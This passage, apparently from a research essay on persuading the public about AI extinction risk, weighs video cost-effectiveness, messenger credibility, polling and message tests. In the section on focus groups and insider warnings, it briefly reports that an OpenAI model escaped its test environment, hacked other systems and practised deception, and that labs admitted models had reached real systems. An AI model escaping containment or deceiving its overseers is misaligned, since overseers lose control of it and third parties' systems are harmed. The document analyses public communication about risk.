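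They also subtracted a channel's income from its costs. The podcast *Cognitive Revolution* cost about $750,000 and earned $500,000, so counting only the net cost of about $250,000 tripled its minutes per dollar. This method is reasonable for a donor asking what a grant will buy, but it doesn't measure whether long conversations persuade people.

Chen works at Manifund, which funds AI safety videos, and wrote that Manifund might fund more of them, perhaps through a fellowship at Mox. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* then cited about 120 viewer minutes per dollar as a reason to train 20 new creators. However, Chen and Abramovitch published their assumptions and invited people to change them, and many readers did.

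In the comments on the forum version of *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Michael Trazzi objected that the analysis had undercounted viewing of his TikTok clips by a factor of ten. His corrected figures gave about 160 minutes per dollar, even at the higher cost that Abramovitch insisted on. Chen and Abramovitch had given the clips an overall quality weight of 0.1, while Trazzi, who had an interest in the result, arrived at 1.0. With his viewing figures, the clips score about 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar under their weight and 160 under his.

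The high weight for Miles's audience also came from an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles first. But he met nearly all of them at Mox or at a regular social event in San Francisco. Their answers are good evidence that Miles is well known among people already close to the field, but we can't infer much from them about whether his videos change the minds of people outside it.

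A more basic objection is that a viewer's hundredth minute is probably worth less than the first. One reader re-ranked the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, six times as many as the runner-up. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act because of a video shorter than a minute. Yet he too seems to value extra minutes less. He wasn't sure whether he would rather have 4 million people watch an hour or 100 million watch two minutes, but he was fairly sure he would choose the hour if 5 or 6 million watched it. That makes an hour worth about 20 times as much as two minutes, although it is 30 times as long.

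Viewing time measures only attention. If a channel's subscribers already believe that AI could kill everyone, another hour of video may not change their beliefs.

### How many clips equal a talk?

A rough calculation can compare a clip with a talk using changes in belief instead. Suppose that finishing a clip raises a viewer's estimate by one point, about what short written arguments seem to achieve, and that attending a talk raises it by six. Suppose too that people who leave a clip early don't change their minds at all. Six people must then finish the clip to match one person at the talk. For a talk with an audience of 180, the total is:

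180 × 6 ÷ 1 = 1,080 people

Trazzi reported that 15.5% of viewers finished his most popular TikTok. At that rate, about 7,000 people would have to start a clip for 1,080 to finish it (1,080 ÷ 0.155). Those views would cost about $32 at 217 views per dollar.

The one-point assumption may be too high, because participants in the experiments were paid to read, while people on TikTok are scrolling past. The table shows the results if a clip has a smaller effect.

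| Rise per person who finishes | People who must finish | Views needed | Cost at 217 views per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,080 | about 7,000 | $32 |
| 0.5 points | 2,160 | about 14,000 | $64 |
| 0.1 points | 10,800 | about 70,000 | $321 |

Trazzi's most popular clip had 1.4 million views, and about 217,000 people finished it. Even if each of them shifted by only a tenth of a point, the total would match that of 20 talks. But most clips get far fewer views, and a talk can also reach people outside the room. The Harvard talk, for example, was recorded and put on YouTube.

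The answer could also depend on how long each effect lasts. If a talk's effect lasted and a clip's vanished within a day, no number of views would make them equal a month later. If the talk kept three times as large a share of its effect as the clip did, the clip would need three times as many views as it would if both effects lasted equally well.

Adding up points also assumes that moving six people by one point is as good as moving one person by six. Someone who goes from 20% to 21% will probably do nothing differently, while someone who goes from 40% to 70% might join a campaign. About 5% of the people who finished Trazzi's clip, or 11,000, then followed his account, so a short clip can at least lead some viewers to longer material.

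A message can also prompt action without being long. A commenter on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* reported that a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations got 80,000 views and led to about 2,000 emails to elected representatives, or one for every 40 views. A collaboration between a campaign group and a much larger channel had produced far fewer emails. The commenter attributed the difference to the Siliconversations video repeatedly asking viewers to write, whereas most videos explain the risk and leave a link underneath.

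## Who is believed when they warn of extinction?

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against experience, so whether people accept one depends partly on what they think of the messenger. Listeners may judge the messenger's expertise (whether they are in a position to know), honesty (whether they say what they really think) and shared identity (whether they seem to have the same values or loyalties as the listener). Listeners may also consider whether the messenger is speaking against their own interest, as when someone loses money or a career by giving the warning.

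A warning of extinction is weak evidence unless the messenger is both expert and honest. On the Bayesian view, a warning is evidence only if the messenger is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. An honest person who knows nothing about AI might raise the alarm either way, and so might an expert who says whatever serves their own interests. Speaking against one's own interest matters mainly as a sign of honesty, because few people will tell a lie that harms them. Sharing an identity with the audience can also suggest honesty, and it affects whether people listen at all.

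The table gives a rough assessment of six kinds of messenger.

| Messenger | Expertise | Honesty | Shared identity | Against own interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic scientists | High, but few see unreleased systems | Most people assume it | Weaker with conservatives | Seldom, and alarm can bring attention |
| Company chiefs | High, with access to unreleased systems | Many people doubt it | Weak | In dispute |
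| Employees who resign | High, but it dates quickly | Resigning supports it | Moderate | Yes, if they give up pay or shares |
| Politicians | Second-hand | Many people doubt it | Strong within their party | Only if they defy party or donors |
| Clergy | Low on AI, higher on ethics | Depends on the listener's faith | Strong within their congregation | Seldom |
| Journalists | Second-hand | Depends on the listener's party | Depends on the listener's party | Seldom, because alarm attracts readers |

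The heads of AI companies know things that their listeners can't check. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of those who build it worry that it could destroy humanity. Someone who knows AI as a better search engine has to take an insider's word that it could be so dangerous, and the insiders who know most tend to own shares in their companies.

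Clergy have the opposite problem. Fox News reports that Pope Leo XIV has called for strong oversight of AI. He has no special knowledge of whether AI systems will escape human control, but he can speak with authority on whether anyone has the right to take that risk. Americans seem to want both technical expertise and moral judgment. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), they thought policy debates should give 57% of their attention to science and 42% to the public's values.

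Politicians can rely on other people's expertise. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, admitted in a video that he couldn't see the future. Common Dreams reported that he cited whistleblowers' warnings as evidence that AI companies needed reining in. But a candidate who repeats a warning also associates it with their party.

Surveys have found that women are more supportive of pausing AI than men are. Some people worry that the public will ignore warnings that come mostly from male technologists, but if this were a serious obstacle, women would probably be less receptive than men.

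### How far Americans trust each group

Pollsters have measured trust in most of these groups, but with different questions. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in September 2026 about the leaders of AI companies. Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults in May 2026 whom they trusted to make decisions about AI, in a poll published in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). The Pew Research Center asked about confidence in scientists, and separately about confidence in journalists to act in the public's best interests.

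| Group | Source | Share with at least some trust or a fair amount of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in general | Pew Research Center | 77% |
| Independent scientists | Washington AI Network | 54% |
| The general public | Washington AI Network | 47% |
| Journalists | Pew Research Center | 43% |
| State governments | Washington AI Network | 41% |
| Congress | Washington AI Network | 36% |
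| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll | 24% |

The 24% for company leaders combines 3% who had a lot of trust in them and 21% who had some. Another 74% had little or no trust, including 45% who had none. The two figures for scientists probably differ because the questions did. A person can believe what scientists say about AI without wanting them to decide what happens to it.

The national averages combine groups with very different levels of confidence. Only 24% of Republicans and Republican leaners had confidence in journalists, compared with 61% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Confidence in clergy depends more on religion than on party. Pew found that 64% of religiously affiliated Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in religious leaders, while three quarters of the unaffiliated had little or none.

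People who use AI most are the most likely to trust the heads of AI companies. When Morning Consult asked whose judgement people would trust more on AI regulation, the general public preferred their member of Congress to an AI chief executive by 34% to 26%, with 40% unsure. The heaviest users preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities and international bodies ranked highest, and researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists also ranked high. One in five respondents trusted nobody, rising to 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. Campaigners therefore can't assume that people who are worried about AI will trust experts to guide them.

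Americans also view AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' ratings of AI scientists, scientists in general and climate scientists on a five-point scale. The ratings of climate scientists are from 2023 and the others are from February 2025.

| Rating | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
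|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |

People rated AI scientists nearly as competent as other scientists but noticeably less trustworthy. AI scientists scored worst on an item about unintended consequences. That may not make people doubt their warnings about extinction, because someone who thinks AI research has unintended consequences already accepts part of the argument. The label "AI scientists" covers both professors who warn about AI and engineers who build it, and people may have had the engineers in mind.

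Opinions of AI scientists depended much less on politics, which gave them one advantage over other scientists. Across all the items, liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists.

### Does a more trusted messenger persuade more?

People can trust one messenger much more than another without finding that messenger much more persuasive. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text about AI and the environment from either a scientist or a journalist. The text was either positive, saying that AI saves energy, or negative, saying that it uses as much energy as whole countries do. The fifth group read nothing.

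The researchers then asked how AI would affect the environment, on a scale from −100 to 100. The table shows the change compared with reading nothing.

| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message moved people by 20 to 30 points, and the messenger by two at most. Brodeur and colleagues measured more than a dozen outcomes, including support for regulation, and the messenger made a difference to only one. People became somewhat keener on fridges with AI when the good news came from a scientist. With that many outcomes, chance alone would often produce one such result. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on household heating, in which the choice among four messengers, who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, made no difference.

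This may be partly because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers of both versions could trust the claim as coming from scientists, even if they had a low opinion of the press.

The results of this experiment may not carry over to extinction risk. People can measure AI's electricity use today, so a reader may reasonably assume that a journalist would get it roughly right. Extinction risk can't be measured that way, so the messenger's judgement ought to count for more. Neither the scientist nor the journalist had an obvious financial motive. In Madsen and Wong's experiment, where participants knew which sources were unreliable, the source mattered a great deal. Comparing a professor with a chief executive might therefore produce a larger difference than comparing a scientist with a journalist.

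Although the negative text was only about energy, it lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general, a topic closer to extinction, by 10.5 points. The effect was statistically significant whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist.

Another way to use scientists' credibility is to report that they agree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* found in experiments that such messages raised support. The study drew on the gateway belief model, which holds that people who learn that most scientists agree on something become more likely to believe it themselves, and then to support policies based on it. It also examined the role of "collective scientific efficacy", roughly confidence in what scientists can achieve together.

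These results are even less relevant to extinction risk than those on energy use, because they concern support for AI that benefits society. Someone with great confidence in scientists might be more hopeful about those benefits but less afraid of extinction, because they expect scientists to prevent it. There is also no expert consensus that extinction is likely. Anyone describing expert opinion honestly has to say that the typical researcher thinks the chance is small but far from negligible, and the AI Impacts poll suggests that this can easily reassure people.

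No known randomized experiment has given members of the public the same warning about AI extinction from different messengers. The closest is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts: a piece by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an older warning about technology by Bill Joy; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; or a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Because each writer made a different argument, any difference in the experts' reactions could come from the argument rather than the writer. Experts can also judge the reasoning themselves, so they presumably depend on the messenger less than the public does.

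### Three executives and a break-in

The most suggestive evidence on catastrophic risk comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of research, in late July and mid-August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they hear.

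In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, more had emerged about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Most participants had not heard the story before, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed real.

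The August script removed the executives and added the break-in at the same time, so these focus groups can't establish that events persuade conservatives and executives don't, though that may well be true. Perhaps the executives had been putting conservatives off, and removing them would have improved the script even without the break-in. Or perhaps the break-in was so persuasive that it would have worked just as well with the executives still in the script.

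Engagious made other changes between the rounds. The August script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made people who were thinking the same less resistant. It also replaced a weak argument, that AI makes people dumber, with the more popular one that AI is dehumanising. Participants may have accepted the later claims more readily because they had agreed with the earlier ones.

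Chance could also explain much of the change, since each round had only a few groups and the August groups may have had a different mix of people. Focus groups are small, and the published findings do not give the number of participants. Participants also influence one another, so one persuasive sceptic or one frightened person can sway a whole group.

Researchers could separate the explanations by randomly assigning people to versions of the script that include the executives, the break-in, both or neither. Testing the political difference would require a fairly large sample because researchers would be comparing two uncertain differences instead of two averages. If answers vary as much as in the earlier calculation for AI Impacts, they would need about 2,000 people to detect a difference between two versions that is three points larger among liberals than among conservatives.

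Believing the break-in story also requires trusting its source. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves announced that summer that their models had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems. A company has little to gain from admitting that it lost control of its product, so conservatives who dismissed Altman's predictions may have been willing to believe his company's admission.

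Conservatives are open to the idea of extinction. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters in Politico's September poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain.

### The insider warnings of September 2026

The researcher who resigned on 8 September 2026 was Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In his announcement on the social platform X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) counted more than 115 million views by the next day, and a day later Forlini (2026) put the figure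 at over 150 million. (A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several.)

Others at the company soon backed Coxon. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called him correct. Hubinger was the senior researcher who put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Amodei then published an essay calling on leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Landymore reported that Musk and Altman endorsed it. President Trump, however, said he had no concerns about extinction and was soon calling such fears a hoax, according to SmarterArticles.

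The strongest reason to believe Coxon is that he gave up his shares when he resigned. He told Axios that he had left after four months, when employees must stay for six before their shares vest. He could have kept them by waiting two months to make the same speech. Other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety before him, but they had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which someone inventing a scandal would be unlikely to volunteer.

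He had some financial interest in the matter because he still held shares in OpenAI, which would gain value if alarm about AI impressed investors and lose value if it led to strict regulation. Attention can also be a reward, and The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, ran a sceptical column on who benefits from the alarm. Forlini did not dispute his sincerity but complained that he had failed to tell people what to do.

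The size of his audience is weak evidence of how credible people found him. Opinion had turned against the industry months earlier, for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March, and that by September 77% of Americans were worried about electricity prices rising. People who already resent an industry will readily share an insider's attack on it. Warnings by less disaffected authority figures may have less effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) judged that such warnings had received plenty of news coverage since the release of ChatGPT, but found little strong evidence that they had increased public interest.

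How much the later warnings added depends on how independent they were. Take the listener in the earlier example, who starts at 10% and thinks that a certain scientist is three times as likely to sound the alarm if the danger is real. If two such scientists reach their views separately, hearing both should take her to 50%:

(10 ÷ 90) × 3 × 3 = 1, or even odds

If the second scientist is only repeating the first, she should stop at 25%. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all worked at the same company, where they presumably heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement falls somewhere between those cases. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an appeal that summer asking the American government to pace AI development. So many signatures are good evidence that the fear is common inside the companies, but they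 likewise fall far short of 1,000 separate assessments of the danger.

### Candour or marketing?

Coxon wrote in his post that the alarm was "not a marketing stunt", evidently because he expected people to think it was. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that warns that its product could become powerful enough to kill everyone is also telling investors that it could become powerful enough to do almost anything. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. As Huamani points out, Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible company, and warnings fit that image. A joint slowdown could also benefit the leading companies by making it harder for rivals to catch up.

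The best argument for the marketing theory is that the executives have not stopped building AI. Most people who thought their work had even a 5% chance of killing everyone they love would find other work. Executives can reply that less careful competitors would continue without them. That may be true, but it is also convenient for them to believe. Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China inside Anthropic, which helped to justify continuing.

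The main argument that the warnings are sincere is that they hurt the companies giving them. Axios reported that AI companies were "in full panic" over public dislike of AI even before the September warnings. A columnist in The Blaze noted that in one poll, Americans viewed AI more negatively than every politician and institution it asked about. If the warnings are advertising, they are failing with the public, and they give legislators a reason to regulate. Someone who thinks the warnings are marketing can answer that they are aimed at investors, who may not mind if the public is afraid.

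That answer works less well for the more damaging statements. SmarterArticles reports that Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence, which means making sure an AI far cleverer than people would do what they want. He said it was not clearly on track to find one. That admission seems unlikely to attract investors. The theory also doesn't explain why Coxon gave up his shares, or why academics with no stake in these companies give similar warnings.

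An executive can believe a warning and also notice that it helps to raise money. On the evidence, most employees who speak out probably mean what they say. It is more plausible that marketing explains why companies tolerate these employees' warnings, and how executives choose their words, than that the fear is fake.

The public also leans towards thinking the warnings are sincere. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders believed their own warnings, while 26% called the warnings a marketing stunt. Yet later that month, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those leaders. If the same people had answered both polls, at least 24% would have distrusted the leaders but thought the warnings sincere (50 + 74 − 100). It is reasonable to hold both views, because even someone with a poor reputation for honesty is more believable when criticising their own product.

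People who warn of extinction can be sincere and still be wrong. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can test against a record of past extinctions. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, one of the sceptics quoted that September, called *Terminator* scenarios a distraction from real problems, and she could be right even if everyone at Anthropic is truly frightened. A listener who accepts that Coxon gave up his shares in good faith still has to decide whether three years of training AI models made him good at predicting their effects on the world.

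## Do warnings about nearer harms work better than warnings of extinction?

Campaigners who want governments to regulate AI could talk about jobs or about what chatbots do to children instead of extinction, and hope that the resulting laws also make a catastrophe less likely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues, recommends this approach. It argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and offers psychological reasons for the failure.

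### Picking the best and worst of four

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

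Market researchers call this maximum difference scaling. It stops people from giving every message four out of five, as they often do on rating scales. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

In an invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once.

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
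|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

These scores always add up to zero because every question produces one winner and one loser, so some message has to come last. The table would look the same whether all 100 people would write to their representative after reading any of the four messages or none of them would. The low score for extinction means only that people preferred the other messages.

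In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also scored well, and the three of them had the most consistent results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and the bottom.

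The choice of messages is a bigger worry. One mental health message, in which someone complained that an AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. The other two averaged about zero. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen sentence could also have lowered the average for existential risk.

The ranking also doesn't divide neatly into near and distant harms. Inequality and mental health are present problems, yet they ranked below weapons of mass destruction, which could kill millions. In the AI Impacts poll, arguments about people misusing AI to build catastrophic weapons were also among the most persuasive. Perhaps whether a harm was already on people's minds matters more than how soon it might arrive. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the scores for weapons.

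Their summary describes existential risk as the worst theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. That fits YouGov's 2023 poll, in which young adults were more concerned about extinction than older adults.

Even the winning theme may not produce much action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey measured only people's predictions of what would move them to act.

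The test also didn't measure belief before and after. Someone might pick a message about jobs over one about extinction because they think extinction is nonsense, or because they are already convinced of the danger and have nothing new to learn. So the ranking doesn't show which message would make people think extinction more likely.

The results look different when people rate each concern separately. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey from the same month in which 403 Americans rated how worried they were about 16 possible problems with AI. Jobs came fourth, behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. The average answer was at least "somewhat concerned" for every problem except the suffering of AI systems. The list included superintelligence, which the survey defined as AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains. Superintelligence isn't the same as extinction,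 but the result shows that people can worry about a theme even if it loses to others in a direct comparison.

People in that survey who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the others. Campaigners may therefore not have to choose between warning of nearer harms and warning of extinction, especially since the extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested did not reduce concern about present harms.

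### Do people recoil from thoughts of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues think that people dismiss extinction warnings partly because the warnings remind them that they will die. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the knowledge of death by defending their self-esteem and the values of their culture. On this view, a message as blunt as "everyone dies" may catch people's attention but also lead them to reject it.

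Psychologists have struggled to reproduce the theory's best-known effect. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred a writer who argued for the United States over one who argued against it. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff report that 21 American laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 2,200 people. Half of the laboratories got detailed advice from the original researchers and half worked from the published method alone, but neither group found the effect. An analysis of pooled earlier studies had estimated the effect at 0.82 standard deviations, but across the 21 laboratories it was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

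Klein and colleagues stop short of concluding that the effect doesn't exist. The laboratories gathered their data in the months around the 2016 presidential election, when feelings about America may have been unusual, and at least one of the original researchers objected to the timing. But later work has not supported the theory either. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that most ways of analysing the same data yield evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed replications, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

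A more modest part of the theory has held up. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had about 3,400 people in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Some then filled in the missing letters of words such as COFF _ _, which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death came up with more death-related words, especially if they did the task straight away.

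An extinction warning probably does bring death to mind, but there is no good evidence that thinking about death then leads people to reject the warning. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this happening with AI. The experiments on AI messages mostly suggest the opposite. For instance, the Oxford student's most frightening article raised perceived risk more than the hopeful ones did.

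But outside paid experiments, people who dislike thinking about death can scroll past extinction warnings. That might explain why the public seemed indifferent in 2025, but it explains less well why Jacob Coxon's warning spread across X in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people were discovering that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction.

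### Exponential growth

People underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up. Something that doubles every six months will be 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as large after five years, and most people guess far less. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that even well-educated people who know about this bias have it. They argue that the bias makes a scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems accelerate the research that produces their successors, feel unrealistic.

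The bias is well established and may explain one objection people gave Rethink Priorities in 2023, that AI was not a threat yet.

People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth is a weaker explanation for why warnings about job loss work better than warnings about extinction. A forecast that AI will replace most workers also depends on rapid improvement, so people who underestimate that improvement should doubt both forecasts. The bias may still weaken extinction warnings more, because today's AI can already do some people's work but can't overpower humanity. No known experiment has tested this, but researchers could do so by explaining exponential growth to half of a group before everyone reads the same warning.

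### Does a danger have to feel personal?

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. Any parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has been outcompeted by a superintelligent machine. As evidence, they cite Google data showing that few people searched for "AI extinction" even when the 2023 statement was in the news, whereas searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose together in August 2025, after reports linked a Californian teenager's suicide to a chatbot.

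This argument draws on the self-reference effect, the psychological finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. That finding is mainly about memory, and people can remember a warning without believing it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant test, in which AI helped people write stories about their own lives under circumstances they had never experienced.

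Each participant answered questions about their life, and the AI system used the answers to write the start of a story about them. In one experiment's story, the participant had to wait 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the other's, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted their day. The participant then continued the story, with the AI suggesting short pieces of text. Other people read an expert-written story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the effects of the personal story in standard deviations.

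| Subject | Compared with | How close the danger felt | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert-written story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.10 |
| Satellite attack | Expert-written story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellite attack | Unrelated writing | +0.90 | +0.67 |

The personal stories made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but they clearly raised support for action only on satellites. The 0.10 increase for science funding could be due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected satellites to be easier because the subject is less politically divisive. Between the experiments, they also replaced two policy questions with seven more sensitive ones, which may account for some of the difference.

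The satellite result suggests that a danger can feel personal even if no one taking part has lived through it, which is encouraging for anyone warning of extinction. The effects on closeness and support were generally larger among people who knew little about the subject. But the science funding result shows that a danger can come to feel personal without people's opinions changing much. Neither experiment measured how likely people thought the danger was.

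Concern about AI doesn't seem to depend on fear for oneself. In the survey that Travis M. describes, 43% of people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

Warnings of extinction can also be personal. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who came across the insiders' warnings on her phone while walking home from her children's elementary school and stopped abruptly. One parent's reaction proves little, but it shows that treating children and extinction as competing themes is artificial, since a message about whether today's children will live to grow up is about both.

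### A harm with no victims yet

Journalists and charities often describe one victim to make a large problem vivid. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, stories about a single victim of AI produced slightly more concern than statistical ones. The difference was 0.06 points on their measure and was unlikely to be due to chance.

About two thirds of that difference (0.04 of the 0.06) was associated with how vivid people found the stories. Whether the danger seemed controllable made almost no difference. But Ward and colleagues didn't randomly assign vividness, so something else about the stories could have made them both more vivid and more worrying.

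This result seems to conflict with the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which plain statements about risks to jobs and children did better than emotional storytelling. Length may explain the difference, because Ward and colleagues gave people a whole story, while a message of a sentence or so barely has room to introduce a victim.

Extinction poses a harder problem than lack of space, because it has no victims yet. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2018) explains that people judge an identified victim's case after the event, when they can ask who was to blame, but judge statistical victims' cases beforehand, when responsibility is much less clear. It is easier to be angry with a company whose product harmed a particular child than about a death that may never happen, when people don't agree on which company would cause it.

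Psychologists have also suggested that single victims move people because helping them saves everyone at risk. A child trapped in a well is the only person in danger, whereas saving 1,000 people from a disease that threatens a million can seem trivial. If that is the main reason, warning of extinction may be less of a disadvantage than it seems, since preventing extinction would save everyone at risk.

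An invented victim can help, as in the nerve agent story Ward and colleagues used. But Trippenbach and colleagues warn that films such as *The Terminator* have led people to associate AI takeover with killer robots and charismatic heroes, so another fictional death may make the danger seem more like entertainment. A real incident avoids that problem. The Engagious script used the break-in at Hugging Face to move from present harms to future catastrophe.

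### The case for saying it plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has taken almost the opposite approach. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said that it wanted major powers to stop developing frontier AI worldwide and would tell people bluntly why. It gave three reasons for being blunt. The first was that many other organisations were already offering a milder message in public, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. The second was that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. The third was that nobody would support measures as drastic as a worldwide halt without understanding that the alternative could be everyone's death.

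That last reason holds whichever message is more popular. A campaign about jobs could succeed completely, with the government paying to retrain every displaced worker, while AI development continued at the same speed. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a better outcome, in which anger about nearer harms leads to safety testing, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause. But they accept that a campaign could get no further than something like age limits for chatbots.

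Much of this dispute is therefore about which policies would work. If jobs and children attract more support as themes, people who think testing and audits would greatly reduce the risk have good reason to campaign on them. But a campaign for a halt, from people who think nothing less would work, needs voters who want one, and most of those voters will need to know that it is meant to prevent extinction.

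The claim about honesty is harder to assess. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares discusses SB 1047, a Californian bill that would roughly have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid. He asked why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose annual reports. He thought politicians had sensed this mismatch and assumed the bill was an attempt by large companies to shut out competitors.

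Soares concedes that he and the drafter each read the same events as support for what they already thought. The politicians he quotes, Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, were criticising AI regulation in general, and might have said the same about a blunter bill. Campaigners who emphasise jobs because they care about them are not being dishonest, as they would be if they used jobs to hide their real motive. But an audience that later learns the organisers mainly fear extinction may not give them the benefit of the doubt. Researchers could test this by showing people a campaign about jobs, telling half of them about the organisers' private fears, and asking everyone how much they trust the campaign.

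Soares offers the early reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as evidence that blunt warnings work. Before publication, he and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People with a distant personal connection to the authors also responded warmly. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

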